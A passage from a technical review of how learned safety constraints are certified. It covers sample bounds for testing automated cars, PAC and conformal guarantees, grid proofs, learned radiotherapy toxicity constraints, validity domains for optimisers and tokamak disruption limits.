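The rule also applies to driving, if each mile carries the same small and independent chance of a fatal crash. Zhao and colleagues accept this as an approximation for a car whose software and surroundings stay the same. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. An automated car would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death before we could say with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A much-cited study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the same kind of reasoning to reach its estimates of hundreds of millions of miles.

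Few developers can drive enough miles to demonstrate a low death rate before they sell anything. By 2020, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads. Even with no deaths, that distance would rule out only rates above 15 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo had also simulated more than 10 billion miles, which would be enough if the simulator included every real danger as often as it occurs on the road.

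The target may also be stricter than human performance. Zhao and colleagues mention one death per 10 billion miles as a likely goal, which would take 30 billion miles to demonstrate. Software engineers had met this problem long before, and used the term "ultra-high reliability" for requirements too strict to confirm with any feasible amount of testing. If a system may fail only once in a billion hours, the rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or 10,000 machines running day and night for 34 years. A substantial software update adds to the difficulty, because the hours already logged belong to the old version.

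One way out is to count other evidence as well. Zhao and colleagues start from a single statement that engineers might be able to defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than our design goal". Many different prior beliefs fit that statement, and their method uses whichever one leads to the least favourable conclusion. For tests without failures, their result reduces to approximately

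n ≥ ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − g)

Here p is the highest acceptable failure rate, g is the design goal, θ is the prior confidence that the system meets the goal, and c is the confidence required at the end. With p at one death per 100 million miles, g a hundred times lower and c at 95%, the formula gives these distances:

| Prior confidence in the design goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
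| 10% | 519 million |
| 50% | 297 million |
| 90% | 75 million |

(This confidence is a probability that the system is good enough, so it differs in meaning from the 95% in the zero-failure rule.)

A well-founded prior can therefore replace hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but an unfounded one reduces the required miles by the same amount without evidence to justify it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. If these subsystems don't use machine learning, engineers can verify them by conventional methods and look up how often similarly verified systems later turned out to have faults. This is an advantage of hand-designed constraints, since engineers have a much shorter record of faults for learned ones.

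### Certifying a constraint with its own training data

The zero-failure rule works only for tests that were not used to fit the constraint. A boundary adjusted until it agrees with 3,000 examples will pass a test on those examples even if it does badly on new ones. You can still certify a constraint with its training data, but this takes more data when the function is more flexible.

*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) assumes a known model of the system with unknown random disturbances, such as gusts of wind. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high confidence the error is small. A program chooses a barrier function that satisfies its condition for every recorded disturbance, and the paper compares several ways to bound how often a new disturbance will violate that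 condition.

The scenario approach applies when the barrier function is a weighted sum of m fixed terms and the program only chooses the weights. It requires

n ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

The m appears because at most about m of the samples determine the solution in this kind of optimisation problem. Removing the others would not change it, so they act much like independent tests.

Neural networks are not weighted sums of fixed terms, so they need a more general bound based on the complexity of the function class. The usual measure is the VC dimension D, the largest number of points that functions of the class can divide into "safe" and "unsafe" in every possible way. The bound is

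n ≥ (5/ε)(ln(4/δ) + D ln(40/ε))

For a weighted sum, D is at most m. The next table assumes D = m and shows how many samples each route needs to rule out a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

| Number of weights | Fresh tests | Scenario approach | Complexity bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,000 | 16,000 | 287,000 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 46,000 | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 3,000 | 206,000 | 5.3 million |

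Fresh tests require by far the least data, and the number needed does not depend on how complicated the constraint is. But if the constraint fails and engineers refit it, they can't reuse the same tests, which have become training data. They need new tests for each attempt, and they have to divide the permitted 5% risk of error among the attempts. With ten planned attempts at 0.5% each, every attempt takes 5,300 tests instead of 3,000. Researchers have made this mistake too. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) corrects a published theorem that was invalid because its proof used the same samples at two stages.

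All these numbers concern a single time step. If a system stays safe at each step with probability 1 − ε, the guarantee in the 2026 paper is that it stays safe for k steps with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. A controller that makes ten decisions per second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. With ε at 1 in 1,000, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for those 100 seconds is 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about 1 in 100,000, which takes 4.6 million samples under the scenario approach with 20 weights. But these are samples of the disturbance, which can sometimes be collected safely. For example, a weather station can measure wind gusts without putting an aircraft at risk.

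Without a model, the samples have to be transitions of the system itself, each consisting of a state and the state that follows it. For this case, the 2025 paper guarantees with high confidence that, for at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the states in the safe set, the system stays in the set at the next step with probability at least 1 − α₂. The bound uses the product of α₁ and α₂ as ε, so if both are 1%, ε is 1 in 10,000, and the scenario approach with 20 weights needs about 480,000 transitions. The starting states must be spread over the whole safe set, including its edge, and somebody has to put the system in each of them. Trying many disturbances from the same starting state may reduce the number of starting states needed, but this requires a simulator or a way to reset the machine.

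The guarantee leaves out 1% of states by volume, but a controller may spend much more than 1% of its time in them. Wu and colleagues correctly reply that whether a state is safe depends on where it is, not on how often the system visits it, but how often the system fails depends on both. A controller that saves time by staying close to the boundary could spend most of its time in the excluded 1%.

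### Conformal calibration

A user who already has a trained filter and only needs a good threshold can use conformal calibration, which resembles the way Mootz and colleagues set the thresholds of their maze filters. The user takes n unsafe actions that were not in the training data and sets the threshold on the filter's danger score just low enough to refuse all of them. A new unsafe action gets through only if its score is lower than all n. If the new action comes from the same distribution as the others, each of the n + 1 actions is equally likely to have the lowest score, so this happens with probability 1/(n + 1). To keep the probability at or below ε, the user needs

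n ≥ 1/ε − 1

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, that is 999 unsafe actions. The strictest limit for the maze filters, 0.2%, requires at least 499.

This is only a third of the number that the zero-failure rule requires, because the guarantee is weaker and holds only on average over the calibration sets the user might have drawn. A threshold set with one batch of 999 actions has a 37% chance of letting through more than 1 in 1,000. To be 95% confident in the threshold in use, the user needs 2,996 actions, the same number that the zero-failure rule requires.

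Conformal calibration works for a network of any size and needs no model of the system. But every calibration point has to be an example of the danger itself, and collecting 999 crashes would defeat the purpose of a constraint meant to prevent them.

### Covering every state with a grid

A deterministic guarantee covers every state, including those that statistical guarantees always leave unaccounted for, but it requires a limit on how quickly things can change between samples. This limit is the Lipschitz constant L, an upper bound on how much a quantity changes per unit of distance. Suppose L is 2 and the barrier condition holds at every sample with a margin of 0.1. Within 0.05 of a sample, the margin can shrink by at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, so the condition still holds. If every state lies within 0.05 of some sample, the condition holds everywhere.

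To place samples this densely, one can use a grid. In n dimensions, the centre of a cube with side d is d√n/2 away from the corners. Setting this equal to the largest permitted distance ε gives a spacing of 2ε/√n. For a cube with sides of length 1 and ε = 0.05, the number of samples grows as follows:

| State variables | Spacing | Points per side | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.071 | 15 | 225 |
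| 3 | 0.058 | 18 | 5,832 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 20 | 160,000 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 25 | 244 million |
| 8 | 0.035 | 29 | 500 billion |

The braking car has two state variables, the simulated quadrotor in the previous section has six, and the car model of Sahin and colleagues has eight. Halving ε multiplies the amount of data needed by about 4 with two state variables and by almost 60 with six. A less smooth system also requires a smaller ε, so abrupt changes, such as a tyre losing its grip, take a lot of data to cover.

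The proof holds only if the value of L is large enough. For the barrier function, researchers can calculate a safe upper limit. For the system under control, Mulagaleti and Del Prete estimate L from pairs of sampled states. They divide the distance between the two next states by the distance between the original two, and take the largest result. This method can only underestimate the true constant, because the steepest place may lie between the samples. An underestimate makes the permitted spacing too wide, so a certificate based on this estimate is not a proof of safety and may approve an unsafe constraint.

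### When expert data are enough for a proof

Demonstrations can replace a grid if they are dense enough. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) worked out the required density in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*. A robust output control barrier function allows for errors in the model of the system and in the state estimated from measurements such as camera images. Both errors need a known upper limit.

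The method draws a ball of radius ε around every demonstrated state and treats the union of these balls as the region that the data cover. It labels a thin shell around this region as unsafe, so nobody has to demonstrate a failure. (The shell may be perfectly harmless, but there are no data beyond it.) A program then looks for a smooth function h that meets three requirements at the sampled points:

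- h is at least γ₁ at demonstrated states that are not too close to the shell
- h is at most −γ₂ on the shell
- the barrier condition holds with a margin of γ₃ when the system takes the expert's action

The proof extends each requirement to the states between the samples, which works if the gaps are small compared with the margins.

| What the proof has to show | Largest permitted gap between samples |
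|---|---|
| h is non-negative throughout the inner region | γ₁/L_h |
| h is negative everywhere on the shell | γ₂/L_h |
| A safe action exists for every measurement | γ₃/L_q |

L_h and L_q are the Lipschitz constants of h and the barrier condition. If all the conditions hold, h is a valid barrier function, and a controller that enforces it keeps the system inside the region covered by the data. The certified region is always smaller than the demonstrated one because h must fall from γ₁ to −γ₂ between the demonstrated states and the shell. Its slope cannot exceed L_h, so this requires a buffer of width (γ₁ + γ₂)/L_h.

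These conditions are hard to meet. Lindemann and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that had to stay in its lane. The car had four state variables, and they set γ₁ and γ₂ to 0.05 and γ₃ to 0.01. If the Lipschitz constants were 1, the last condition would allow a gap of 0.01, and a grid that fine has 100 million points in a four-dimensional unit cube. In the version with a camera, they allowed for an error of 0.1 in the car's estimated distance from its path. This error counts towards the gap and would already be ten times that limit, so no number of demonstrations could satisfy the condition. Satisfying it would take a more accurate camera or a much flatter barrier condition.

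The researchers acknowledge that satisfying every condition may be impossible in practice, and their algorithm stops when the conditions hold well enough for the application. In one run on a course outside the training data, the car collided even though its controller knew the exact state. The theorem can still guide data collection. For example, demonstrations in which the expert steers firmly away from danger are more useful because they satisfy the barrier condition with a larger margin. The earlier paper *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (Lindemann, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives similar conditions for systems that combine smooth motion with sudden jumps, such as a walking robot whose foot hits the ground, but it requires the dynamics to be known.

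### Using fewer samples

A uniform grid is wasteful because most states are nowhere near the boundary. Mulagaleti and Del Prete use this to reduce the number of samples. In discrete time, a barrier condition limits the share of h that the system may lose in one step. They check at the samples that the system loses no more than 20%, with a margin of 0.01, and then prove a looser limit, such as 40%, for all states. Deep inside the safe region, h is large and the difference between 20% and 40% of it leaves a lot of room for error. With β for the looser limit and L_f for the Lipschitz constant of the controlled system, the permitted distance to the nearest sample is

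ε ≤ (0.01 + (β − 0.2)h) / (L_h(L_f + 1 − β))

In their example, L_h is 1.69, L_f is 1.43 and β is 0.4. The permitted distance is then about 0.003 near the boundary and 0.06 at the deepest point, where h is about 1. An area near the deepest point therefore needs several hundred times fewer samples than an equal area near the boundary. The researchers divided the safe region into layers and sampled each only as densely as necessary.

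| Proven limit on the loss of h per step | Samples at uniform density | Samples in layers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.79 million | 274,000 |
| 60% | 2.29 million | 140,000 |
| 80% | 2.06 million | 112,000 |

This is a reduction by a factor of 10 to 18. However, the example has only two state variables, and the number of samples still grows exponentially with dimension. The paper's alternative version, which uses random samples and gives a probabilistic guarantee, has the same problem.

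In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) adapt the sampling density differently. Their method needs no model, only recorded transitions and an upper bound on the system's Lipschitz constant. They connect the sampled states into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and make the barrier function linear on each one. The allowance for error on a triangle is the slope of the barrier function times the Lipschitz constant times the size of the triangle, so small triangles are necessary only where the barrier condition is hard to satisfy. The method can also identify where extra samples would enlarge the safe set. For a linear system with two state variables, it produced a safe set close to the largest possible.

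Because of this allowance, the method can find only safe sets in which the system moves strictly inwards from the boundary, so it misses any set where the best available action keeps the system on the boundary. Dividing the space into triangles also becomes difficult above about six dimensions, although Strong and colleagues cite recent algorithms that can handle up to 17.

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) concentrate on the states that are hardest to classify. They compute a strict and a lenient certificate for a trained controller, then generate new training situations from the states that only the lenient one accepts. Training on these situations improves the controller and narrows the gap between the two certificates. In their experiments, this worked much better than adding random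 disturbances. All these methods reduce the number of samples needed for a given region, and a designer can also shrink the region.

### A guarantee covers only the conditions sampled

Prashant and Easwaran assume that the controller will meet the same distribution of situations in use as in training. They call this assumption trivial, but it is hard to satisfy, and every statistical bound in this section depends on it in some form.

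Suppose a braking constraint fails in 5% of emergency stops on ice and never on other surfaces. If 1% of the test stops are on ice, the overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000, so the constraint qualifies for a certificate that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 stops. In a northern winter where 40% of emergency stops are on ice, the same constraint fails in 1 in 50. The certificate was valid, but only for the mix of surfaces in the tests. More tests with the same mix would estimate the 1-in-2,000 rate more precisely without revealing the winter rate.

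The constraint can also change the distribution by itself, because a filter that corrects a robot's actions can lead the robot into new situations, as happened with the arm that had the smoother filter. Engineers should therefore test the filter and controller together, and test again when the controller changes. A proof by grid avoids this problem because it covers every state in the region, however often the system visits it. But the proof applies to only one particular system, so a proof for the car on a dry road does not cover the car on a wet road.

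Tests can also be less independent than they look. Three thousand stops by one car on one afternoon share the same tyres, temperature and road surface. They may provide little more evidence about other tyres and roads than a single test would.

### Computer time or real trials

A million samples can be easy or impossible to collect, depending on whether they come from a known model or a real machine. With a known model, each sample is a calculation. Mulagaleti and Del Prete checked their 112,000 samples in under six seconds on a laptop with a graphics card, and Jeannin and colleagues could compare the ACAS X table with their formulas at almost 650 billion points. If each sample were a one-minute trial on a real machine, 112,000 samples would take 77 days without a break, and the 244 million points of the six-dimensional grid would take 464 years. Trials near the boundary would also damage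 some of the machines.

So a model makes certification practical, but the certification covers only the constraint's performance in the model. Checking how well the model matches the real system takes real data. The same is true of hand-designed constraints, such as the braking rule with its assumed deceleration a. Supporting a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergency stops will fall short of that value takes about 3,000 representative stops, the same number as for a similar claim about a learned boundary.

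With a written formula, engineers can check the value of a by braking on an empty road and measuring the deceleration, with no obstacle to hit. A single measured value applies to every combination of distance and speed, whereas a boundary learned without the formula needs examples across all of them. The formula needs less data only if it is right. Friction falls as speed rises, so 3,000 stops from 50 km/h would not establish the deceleration at 100 km/h.

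## Does a learned constraint have to be accurate everywhere?

A grid fine enough for a proof covers every state, including many that a given controller never reaches. If a constraint only has to restrain one controller, much of that accuracy is unnecessary. Massiani and colleagues worked out which errors matter in this case.

### The errors that matter to one controller

They assume a filter like the one for the braking car, which applies the permitted action closest to the controller's proposal. Suppose actions are numbers from 0 to 0.8, every action below 0.62 makes failure unavoidable from the current state, and the controller proposes 0.50. With a perfect constraint, the filter would apply 0.62, the closest safe action. A learned constraint gives the same result if it gets the middle two rows of this table right.

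| Action | True status | Effect of an error in the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.38 | dangerous | none, because 0.62 is closer to the proposal |
| From 0.38 to just under 0.62 | dangerous | the filter can apply a dangerous action |
| 0.62 | safe | the filter has to apply something else |
| Above 0.62 | safe | none, because 0.62 is closer to the proposal |

The second row is the critical set for this state. It contains the dangerous actions that are at least as close to the proposal as the best safe action. The full critical set contains these actions for every state from which the system can still avoid failure.

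For any constraint that permits the best safe action in each of those states, Massiani and colleagues prove that the controller behaves exactly as it would under a perfect constraint if and only if the constraint forbids the whole critical set. In the main step of the proof, the filter never applies an action further from the proposal than the best safe action, because the constraint permits that action. Any dangerous action that close belongs to the critical set, which the constraint forbids, so the filter applies a safe action.

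A constraint can therefore make many false safe errors and still keep its controller safe. The theorem also suggests collecting data by running the controller under the current constraint, without deliberately exploring the rest of the space. If the constraint wrongly permits critical actions in some states, the filter will apply them when the controller reaches those states, and the resulting failures will provide the data to correct the constraint.

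### A hovercraft with an incomplete constraint

Massiani and colleagues tried this on their toy hovercraft, whose state s and action are each a single number. The controller proposes the action 0.7 − 0.3s. They started with a cautious estimate of the permitted set and ran 20 episodes, each ending after ten steps or at a failure. Four episodes ended in failure, the last of them episode 15. They then repeated the experiment with a controller that proposes actions at random. It may propose any dangerous action, so its critical set contains all of them, and the constraint has to be right everywhere.

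| Controller | Samples | Share of the true safe set missed | Difference from the best safe controller, as a share of the action range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 − 0.3s | 196 | 43% | 2% on average, 10% at most |
| Random | 197 | 9% | 9% |

The first constraint missed almost half of the safe set, but the controller needed little of the missing part. The experiment doesn't show how much data can be saved by leaving that part out, because the problem was so small that about 200 samples were nearly enough to learn the whole set. The saving is probably larger in systems with many variables, which Massiani and colleagues did not test.

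The method has two drawbacks. It learns about the critical set partly by failing, which is acceptable for a simulated hovercraft but not for an aircraft. The constraint it learns also may not suit another controller. Suppose a new controller proposes 0.30 in the same state as in the example above. The best safe action, 0.62, is now 0.32 away, so every dangerous action is critical, including those below 0.38 that the old constraint did not have to classify correctly. If the old constraint permits 0.30, the filter passes it unchanged. A controller that is still learning keeps changing, and Massiani and colleagues leave open how much data such a controller would need.

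### When an optimiser makes the choice

The theorem also holds if the filter ranks actions by something other than closeness to a proposal. For an optimiser that picks the permitted decision with the lowest objective value, the critical set consists of all dangerous decisions whose objective value is no higher than that of the best safe one. An optimiser can compare very many decisions, so it is likely to find any member of this set that the constraint wrongly permits.

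A radiotherapy planner chooses the intensities of many narrow beams and uses physics to predict the dose that each part of the body will receive. The tumour needs a high dose, and the healthy tissue around it should receive as little as possible. It is much harder to predict how much damage a given dose will do to a particular patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Image Assisted Radiation Oncology* describes the written formulas for this as clinically validated and widely used, but they assume that tissue is equally sensitive in everyone. It cites a study of rectal damage in which a model using features of MRI scans and clinical data reached an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.65 for the formulas alone. (The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who suffers the damage than to one who does not.) Doctors cannot give patients harmful doses to improve such models,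 so the data have to come from past treatments.

Maragno, Buti and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding machine learning based toxicity models within radiotherapy treatment plan optimization*, used these data for a method called optimisation with constraint learning. They wanted to limit the risk of radiation pneumonitis, an inflammation of the lungs, in patients with lung cancer. They first optimised a plan under the usual dose limits, which are the same for all patients. They then trained a model on past patients to predict the risk, and optimised the plan again with the model as an additional constraint:

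maximise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0 and ĥ(x, w) ≤ τ

Here x is the plan, f measures how well it delivers the intended dose, and g contains the hand-designed limits, such as a maximum dose to an organ. The learned function ĥ predicts the probability of pneumonitis from the plan and the patient's fixed characteristics w, such as age. The highest acceptable probability is τ.

Logistic regression adds up weighted risk factors and converts the total into a probability, so the constraint it learns is a straight line. Suppose the total starts at −5, rises by 0.2 for each gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose) of average lung dose, and rises by 1 if the patient already has a lung disease. A risk limit of 20% corresponds to a total of ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, which allows an average lung dose of up to 18 Gy for a patient without lung disease and 13 Gy for a patient with it. If a model uses several measures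 of dose at once, no single dose limit can replace it, and the optimiser has to evaluate the model for every candidate plan. More flexible models also need more data. Maragno and colleagues rate the amount needed as small for linear models, moderate for decision trees and high for neural networks.

For four high-risk patients, the new plans reduced the predicted risk from 95% to 42% on average. They still covered the tumour, although the highest dose to the spinal cord rose slightly in two cases. The average lung dose fell by only 1.78 Gy, a small change for such a large drop in predicted risk. The predictions may be accurate, but they may also be wrong for these particular plans, because the optimiser selected the plans for their low predicted risk. The study compared only predictions, not patient outcomes.

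Even when a model is accurate, an optimiser can choose a plan that the model wrongly classifies as safe. Suppose 1,000 candidate plans would treat the tumour better than the best safe plan, but each has a true risk of 25%, above the 20% limit. If the model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, about 48 of these plans will have a predicted risk below 20%. The model classifies 95% of the 1,000 plans correctly, but the optimiser chooses one of the 48. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, describe this as a general problem in which optimisation systematically exploits small errors in a learned constraint.

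A better optimiser does not solve the problem of errors in a learned constraint, because it can lower the predicted risk either by finding a safer plan or by exploiting an error more thoroughly. *Comparing local and global optimization reveals untapped hybrid potentials* (Ortkamp, Leininger and colleagues, 2026) tested two programs on 15 patients and 120 plans. One searches for the best plan overall, and the other improves a plan step by step and may stop at one that is better only than similar plans. For seven lung patients, the global search reached a predicted risk 1.7 percentage points lower on average, but took 10 to 100 times as long or more. The average lung dose was also about 0.5 Gy lower, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was real, though the confidence interval for the dose difference just includes zero.

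### Keeping the optimiser near its data

A learned model's errors are often largest where there are no data, and optimisers tend to select points there. Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, show this with a neural network trained to predict critics' scores for wines. Their search for the wine with the highest predicted score returned one with both high acidity and a high pH. In the data, as in chemistry, more acidic wines have a lower pH. The radiotherapy equivalent would be a plan with a dose pattern that no past patient has received.

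The usual remedy is to confine the optimiser to a validity domain. There are several ways to draw one:

- A box keeps each variable between its lowest and highest recorded values. It would still permit the impossible wine, because each value is normal on its own.
- A convex hull contains every weighted average of the recorded points. It excludes the wine, but it also includes any empty gaps between clusters of data.
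- An isolation forest consists of decision trees that split the data at random. Unusual points end up alone after a few splits, so the domain permits only points that take more than a set number of splits in every tree.
- An enlarged hull extends a convex hull by a fixed distance in every direction. With 100 variables or more, new data points almost never fall inside the hull of the old ones, so an ordinary hull can be too strict.

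Shi and colleagues compared such domains on 210 test problems with known answers. The convex hull reduced the prediction error at the chosen solution by 49.9%, and the isolation forest by 81.6%. The learned function was the objective, not a constraint. They also centred the data on the true optimum, which favours any method that stays close to the data.

Zhu and Burer (2025), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, add the outcome to the convex hull, so each decision and its predicted outcome must form a pair that is a weighted average of past pairs of decisions and recorded outcomes. This can rule out an ordinary-looking decision whose predicted outcome is implausibly good. They measured how far the chosen solution violated the true constraint in three test problems, and the table gives the median violation relative to the box.

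| Validity domain | Geometric problem, 5 variables | Geometric problem, 10 variables | Setting two prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Convex hull | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Isolation forest | not tested | not tested | 0.66 |
| Hull with outcomes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Hull with outcomes, enlarged by 5% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Hull with outcomes, enlarged by 10% | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

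The ordinary hull barely helped in two of the three problems. The hull with outcomes did much better, but the geometric problems suited it because the true safe set was convex and the hull used only points that had measured as safe. Including unsafe points produced the same trends. In the pricing problem, enlarging the hull with outcomes by 5% removed almost all its benefit. In a larger set of 37,800 experiments with a learned objective, enlarging the hull also usually increased the prediction error.

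Staying near the data can mean missing better solutions. In the pricing problem, the predicted best revenue was almost 11 times further from the true optimum with the outcome hull than with the box. Zhu and Burer consider this acceptable because a solution that breaks the constraint cannot be the true optimum. They designed the method for outcomes on a continuous scale, so it would need adapting for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient developed pneumonitis.

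Comparing results with and without a validity domain also shows how much a solution depends on extrapolation. Zhu and Burer optimised avocado prices in eight regions of the United States, using a model of demand trained on past sales. Without a domain, the optimiser set the price at the permitted maximum of $2.00 in seven regions, for a predicted weekly profit of $45.8 million. Revenue in comparable weeks had averaged $31.1 million. The predicted profit fell to $38.0 million with the convex hull as the domain and to $32.5 million with the outcome hull. Nobody knows the true optimum, but almost a third of the original prediction depended on prices and sales unlike those in the data.

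### Simple models that follow the search

A model that has to be accurate across a whole validity domain may need to be complicated, even though the optimiser visits only a small part of that domain. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil, July 2026) presents a method that fits a new, simpler model at each step. The method is for cases where the data are fixed and nobody can test new points, such as radiotherapy.

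Dynamic Constraint Learning starts at a random point within the data and repeats four steps:

1. Select the data points nearest to the current solution.
2. Fit models of increasing complexity to growing numbers of these points until the error on held-out points stops falling.
3. Find the best solution that satisfies the local model and lies in the convex hull of the selected points.
4. Move to this solution.

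If the local hull contains no solution that satisfies the model, the method allows a violation but penalises it. The method stops if the local model is too inaccurate or the steps become very small.

The first test used 100 noisy data points from a problem with a known minimum of 0. A single polynomial fitted to all the data led the optimiser to a supposed minimum of −11,614, which violated the true constraint by 32,293. The local models, each fitted to 30 to 78 points, did far better. In 16 of the 30 steps, the error on held-out points was below 0.15, the level at which Öztekin and colleagues consider a model reliable. Six of those 16 solutions satisfied the true constraint, nine violated it by less than 1, and one violated it by 5.2. A low error on held-out points did not guarantee a safe solution, and nobody could have identified the six safe ones without knowing the true constraint. The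 comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using local models and how much from staying near the data, because the polynomial's solution probably lay far outside the data.

The other two tests used real data, and the main benefit was less computation.

| | Food basket | Concrete mix |
|---|---|---|
| Learned constraint | people must find the food acceptable | the concrete must be strong enough |
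| Data points available | 5,000 | 1,030 |
| Data points per local model | 600 to 1,200 | 50 to 146 |
| Global model | neural network | 100 decision trees |
| Local models | one small decision tree each | one decision tree each |
| Result | same basket at the same cost | several mixes as cheap or cheaper, in 43 seconds instead of 138 |

For the concrete, Öztekin and colleagues could not check whether the cheaper mixes would be strong enough. The cheapest fell short of the required strength even according to its own local model. The method has no proof of convergence yet, and in practice its solutions kept moving back and forth near the boundary of the learned constraint, where a small error in the model decides whether a solution is safe.

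Each local model uses a small share of the data, but the method still needs plenty of data overall because the path of the search isn't known in advance. It works best with large or clustered datasets. If the data are too sparse for reliable local models, the method uses a single global model instead. A hospital with records of only a few hundred patients might well have too little data for local models.

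### Leaving room for the model's errors

None of these methods gives a probability that the chosen solution is safe. Ovalle and colleagues obtain one by applying conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from held-out examples, to the learned constraint. They train a second model û to predict how large the first model's error will be at each point. Calibration then provides a factor q by which to multiply û. For an upper limit τ, the constraint becomes

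ĥ(x) + q·û(x) ≤ τ

Suppose the limit on a patient's risk is 20% and q is 1.8. A plan with a predicted risk of 15% and an expected error û of 2 percentage points passes, because 15 + 1.8 × 2 = 18.6. A plan with a predicted risk of 14% and an expected error of 5 points fails, because 14 + 1.8 × 5 = 23. The second plan's predicted risk is lower, but the prediction is less reliable. If û is larger where data are sparse, the constraint discourages extrapolation even without a separate validity domain.

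Ovalle and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor that had to produce a minimum flow, and on the food basket problem. They solved 100 optimisation problems with different costs in each case. The conformal method reached its targets of 90% and 95% truly safe solutions in both. On the reactor, ordinary constraint learning missed the 90% target with all four types of model tried. An ensemble of up to 50 models, most of which had to agree, came close only with neural networks. On the food baskets, both of these alternatives missed the target.

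The conformal solutions were about 7% worse on the objective than the ensemble solutions for the reactor and about 1% worse for the food baskets. But they were much faster to compute, about 100 times faster for the reactor.

These results are encouraging, but the 100 problems in each set shared the same calibration data, so they give little evidence of how much the success rate would vary with another dataset. The food basket test was also easier than a real one. Nobody had a formula for whether people would accept a basket, so a neural network trained on all 5,000 baskets served as the truth, and the method had to approximate that network rather than people's judgements.

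The guarantee also depends on an assumption that is hard to verify. An optimiser's solutions do not come from the same distribution as the calibration data, so the ordinary conformal guarantee does not cover them. Ovalle and colleagues instead assume that passing the learned constraint does not change the chance that the error estimate is large enough, either among truly safe decisions or among truly unsafe ones. An optimiser that exploits errors could violate this assumption. They checked it with 1,000 new points per problem and found coverage between 88% and 96% for the 90% target, but an optimiser had not chosen those points. The 100 solved problems are better evidence because their solutions came from an optimiser.

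Even if the assumption holds, a 90% target allows one in ten chosen solutions to break the constraint. That may be acceptable when the result is a food basket that people dislike. A stricter target requires a larger q, and if the model is poor, the margin q·û can become so wide that no decision satisfies the tightened constraint. A radiotherapy planner in that situation would have to accept a higher risk limit, find more patient records or go back to the written dose limits.

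## What can be done when failures are too damaging to collect as data?

The operators of a new fusion reactor will have no failures on record, unlike a hospital, which has records of patients harmed by past treatments. The reactor could be badly damaged before they had enough examples to train on. Researchers have used existing machines to find out what can replace those examples.

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. A large electric current flows through the plasma and helps confine it. The machine runs in pulses called discharges or shots. In a disruption, the plasma suddenly loses confinement, its heat escapes, and then the current collapses. Present machines usually survive this, but in ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, a disruption could produce forces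 larger than the weight of an Airbus A380 and heat loads more than ten times what the most resistant materials can take without melting (Vega, Murari, Dormido-Canto and colleagues, 2022, *Disruption prediction with artificial intelligence techniques in tokamak plasmas*). At full power, ITER's disruption rate must stay below 1% (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026, *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation*).

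A controller can steer the plasma away from a disruption if it has enough warning. If only milliseconds remain, it can instead trigger a mitigation system, which injects material into the plasma to reduce the damage. Both responses need a constraint that marks the states from which a disruption is likely.

### The density limit

Fusion power grows with the square of the plasma's density, so operators want the density to be high. But if it is too high, the edge of the plasma cools abruptly, and the plasma either loses much of its energy or becomes unstable. The usual hand-designed constraint is the Greenwald limit of 1988:

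n_G = I_p/(πa²)

Here I_p is the plasma current in millions of amperes, a is the radius of the plasma's cross-section in metres, and n_G is the highest permitted average density in units of 10²⁰ electrons per cubic metre. EAST, a Chinese tokamak, typically runs at 0.45 million amperes with a radius of 0.45 m, which gives a limit of 0.71. The smaller J-TEXT, also in China, runs at 0.2 million amperes with a radius of 0.25 m, so its limit is 1.02. The Greenwald fraction is the actual density divided by n_G.

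Greenwald's formula came from experimental results, and first-principles derivations came much later. *First-principles density limit scaling in tokamaks based on edge turbulent transport* (2022) derives a limit from the theory of turbulence at the plasma's edge and compares it with data from three tokamaks. Greenwald's formula was meant as a rough upper bound, and some plasmas deviate from it by 50% or more.

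### A learned constraint that fits on one line

Maris, Rea and colleagues (*Collisionality scaling of the tokamak density limit*, 2026) looked for a better formula for the density limit in data from five tokamaks. The data included 325 discharges that reached the limit and 4,359 stable ones. Their program fits a straight boundary between the two groups. When the variables are logarithms, a straight boundary corresponds to a power law, which is a product of variables each raised to a fixed power. The program starts with the most useful variable and adds others one at a time as long as the predictions improve.

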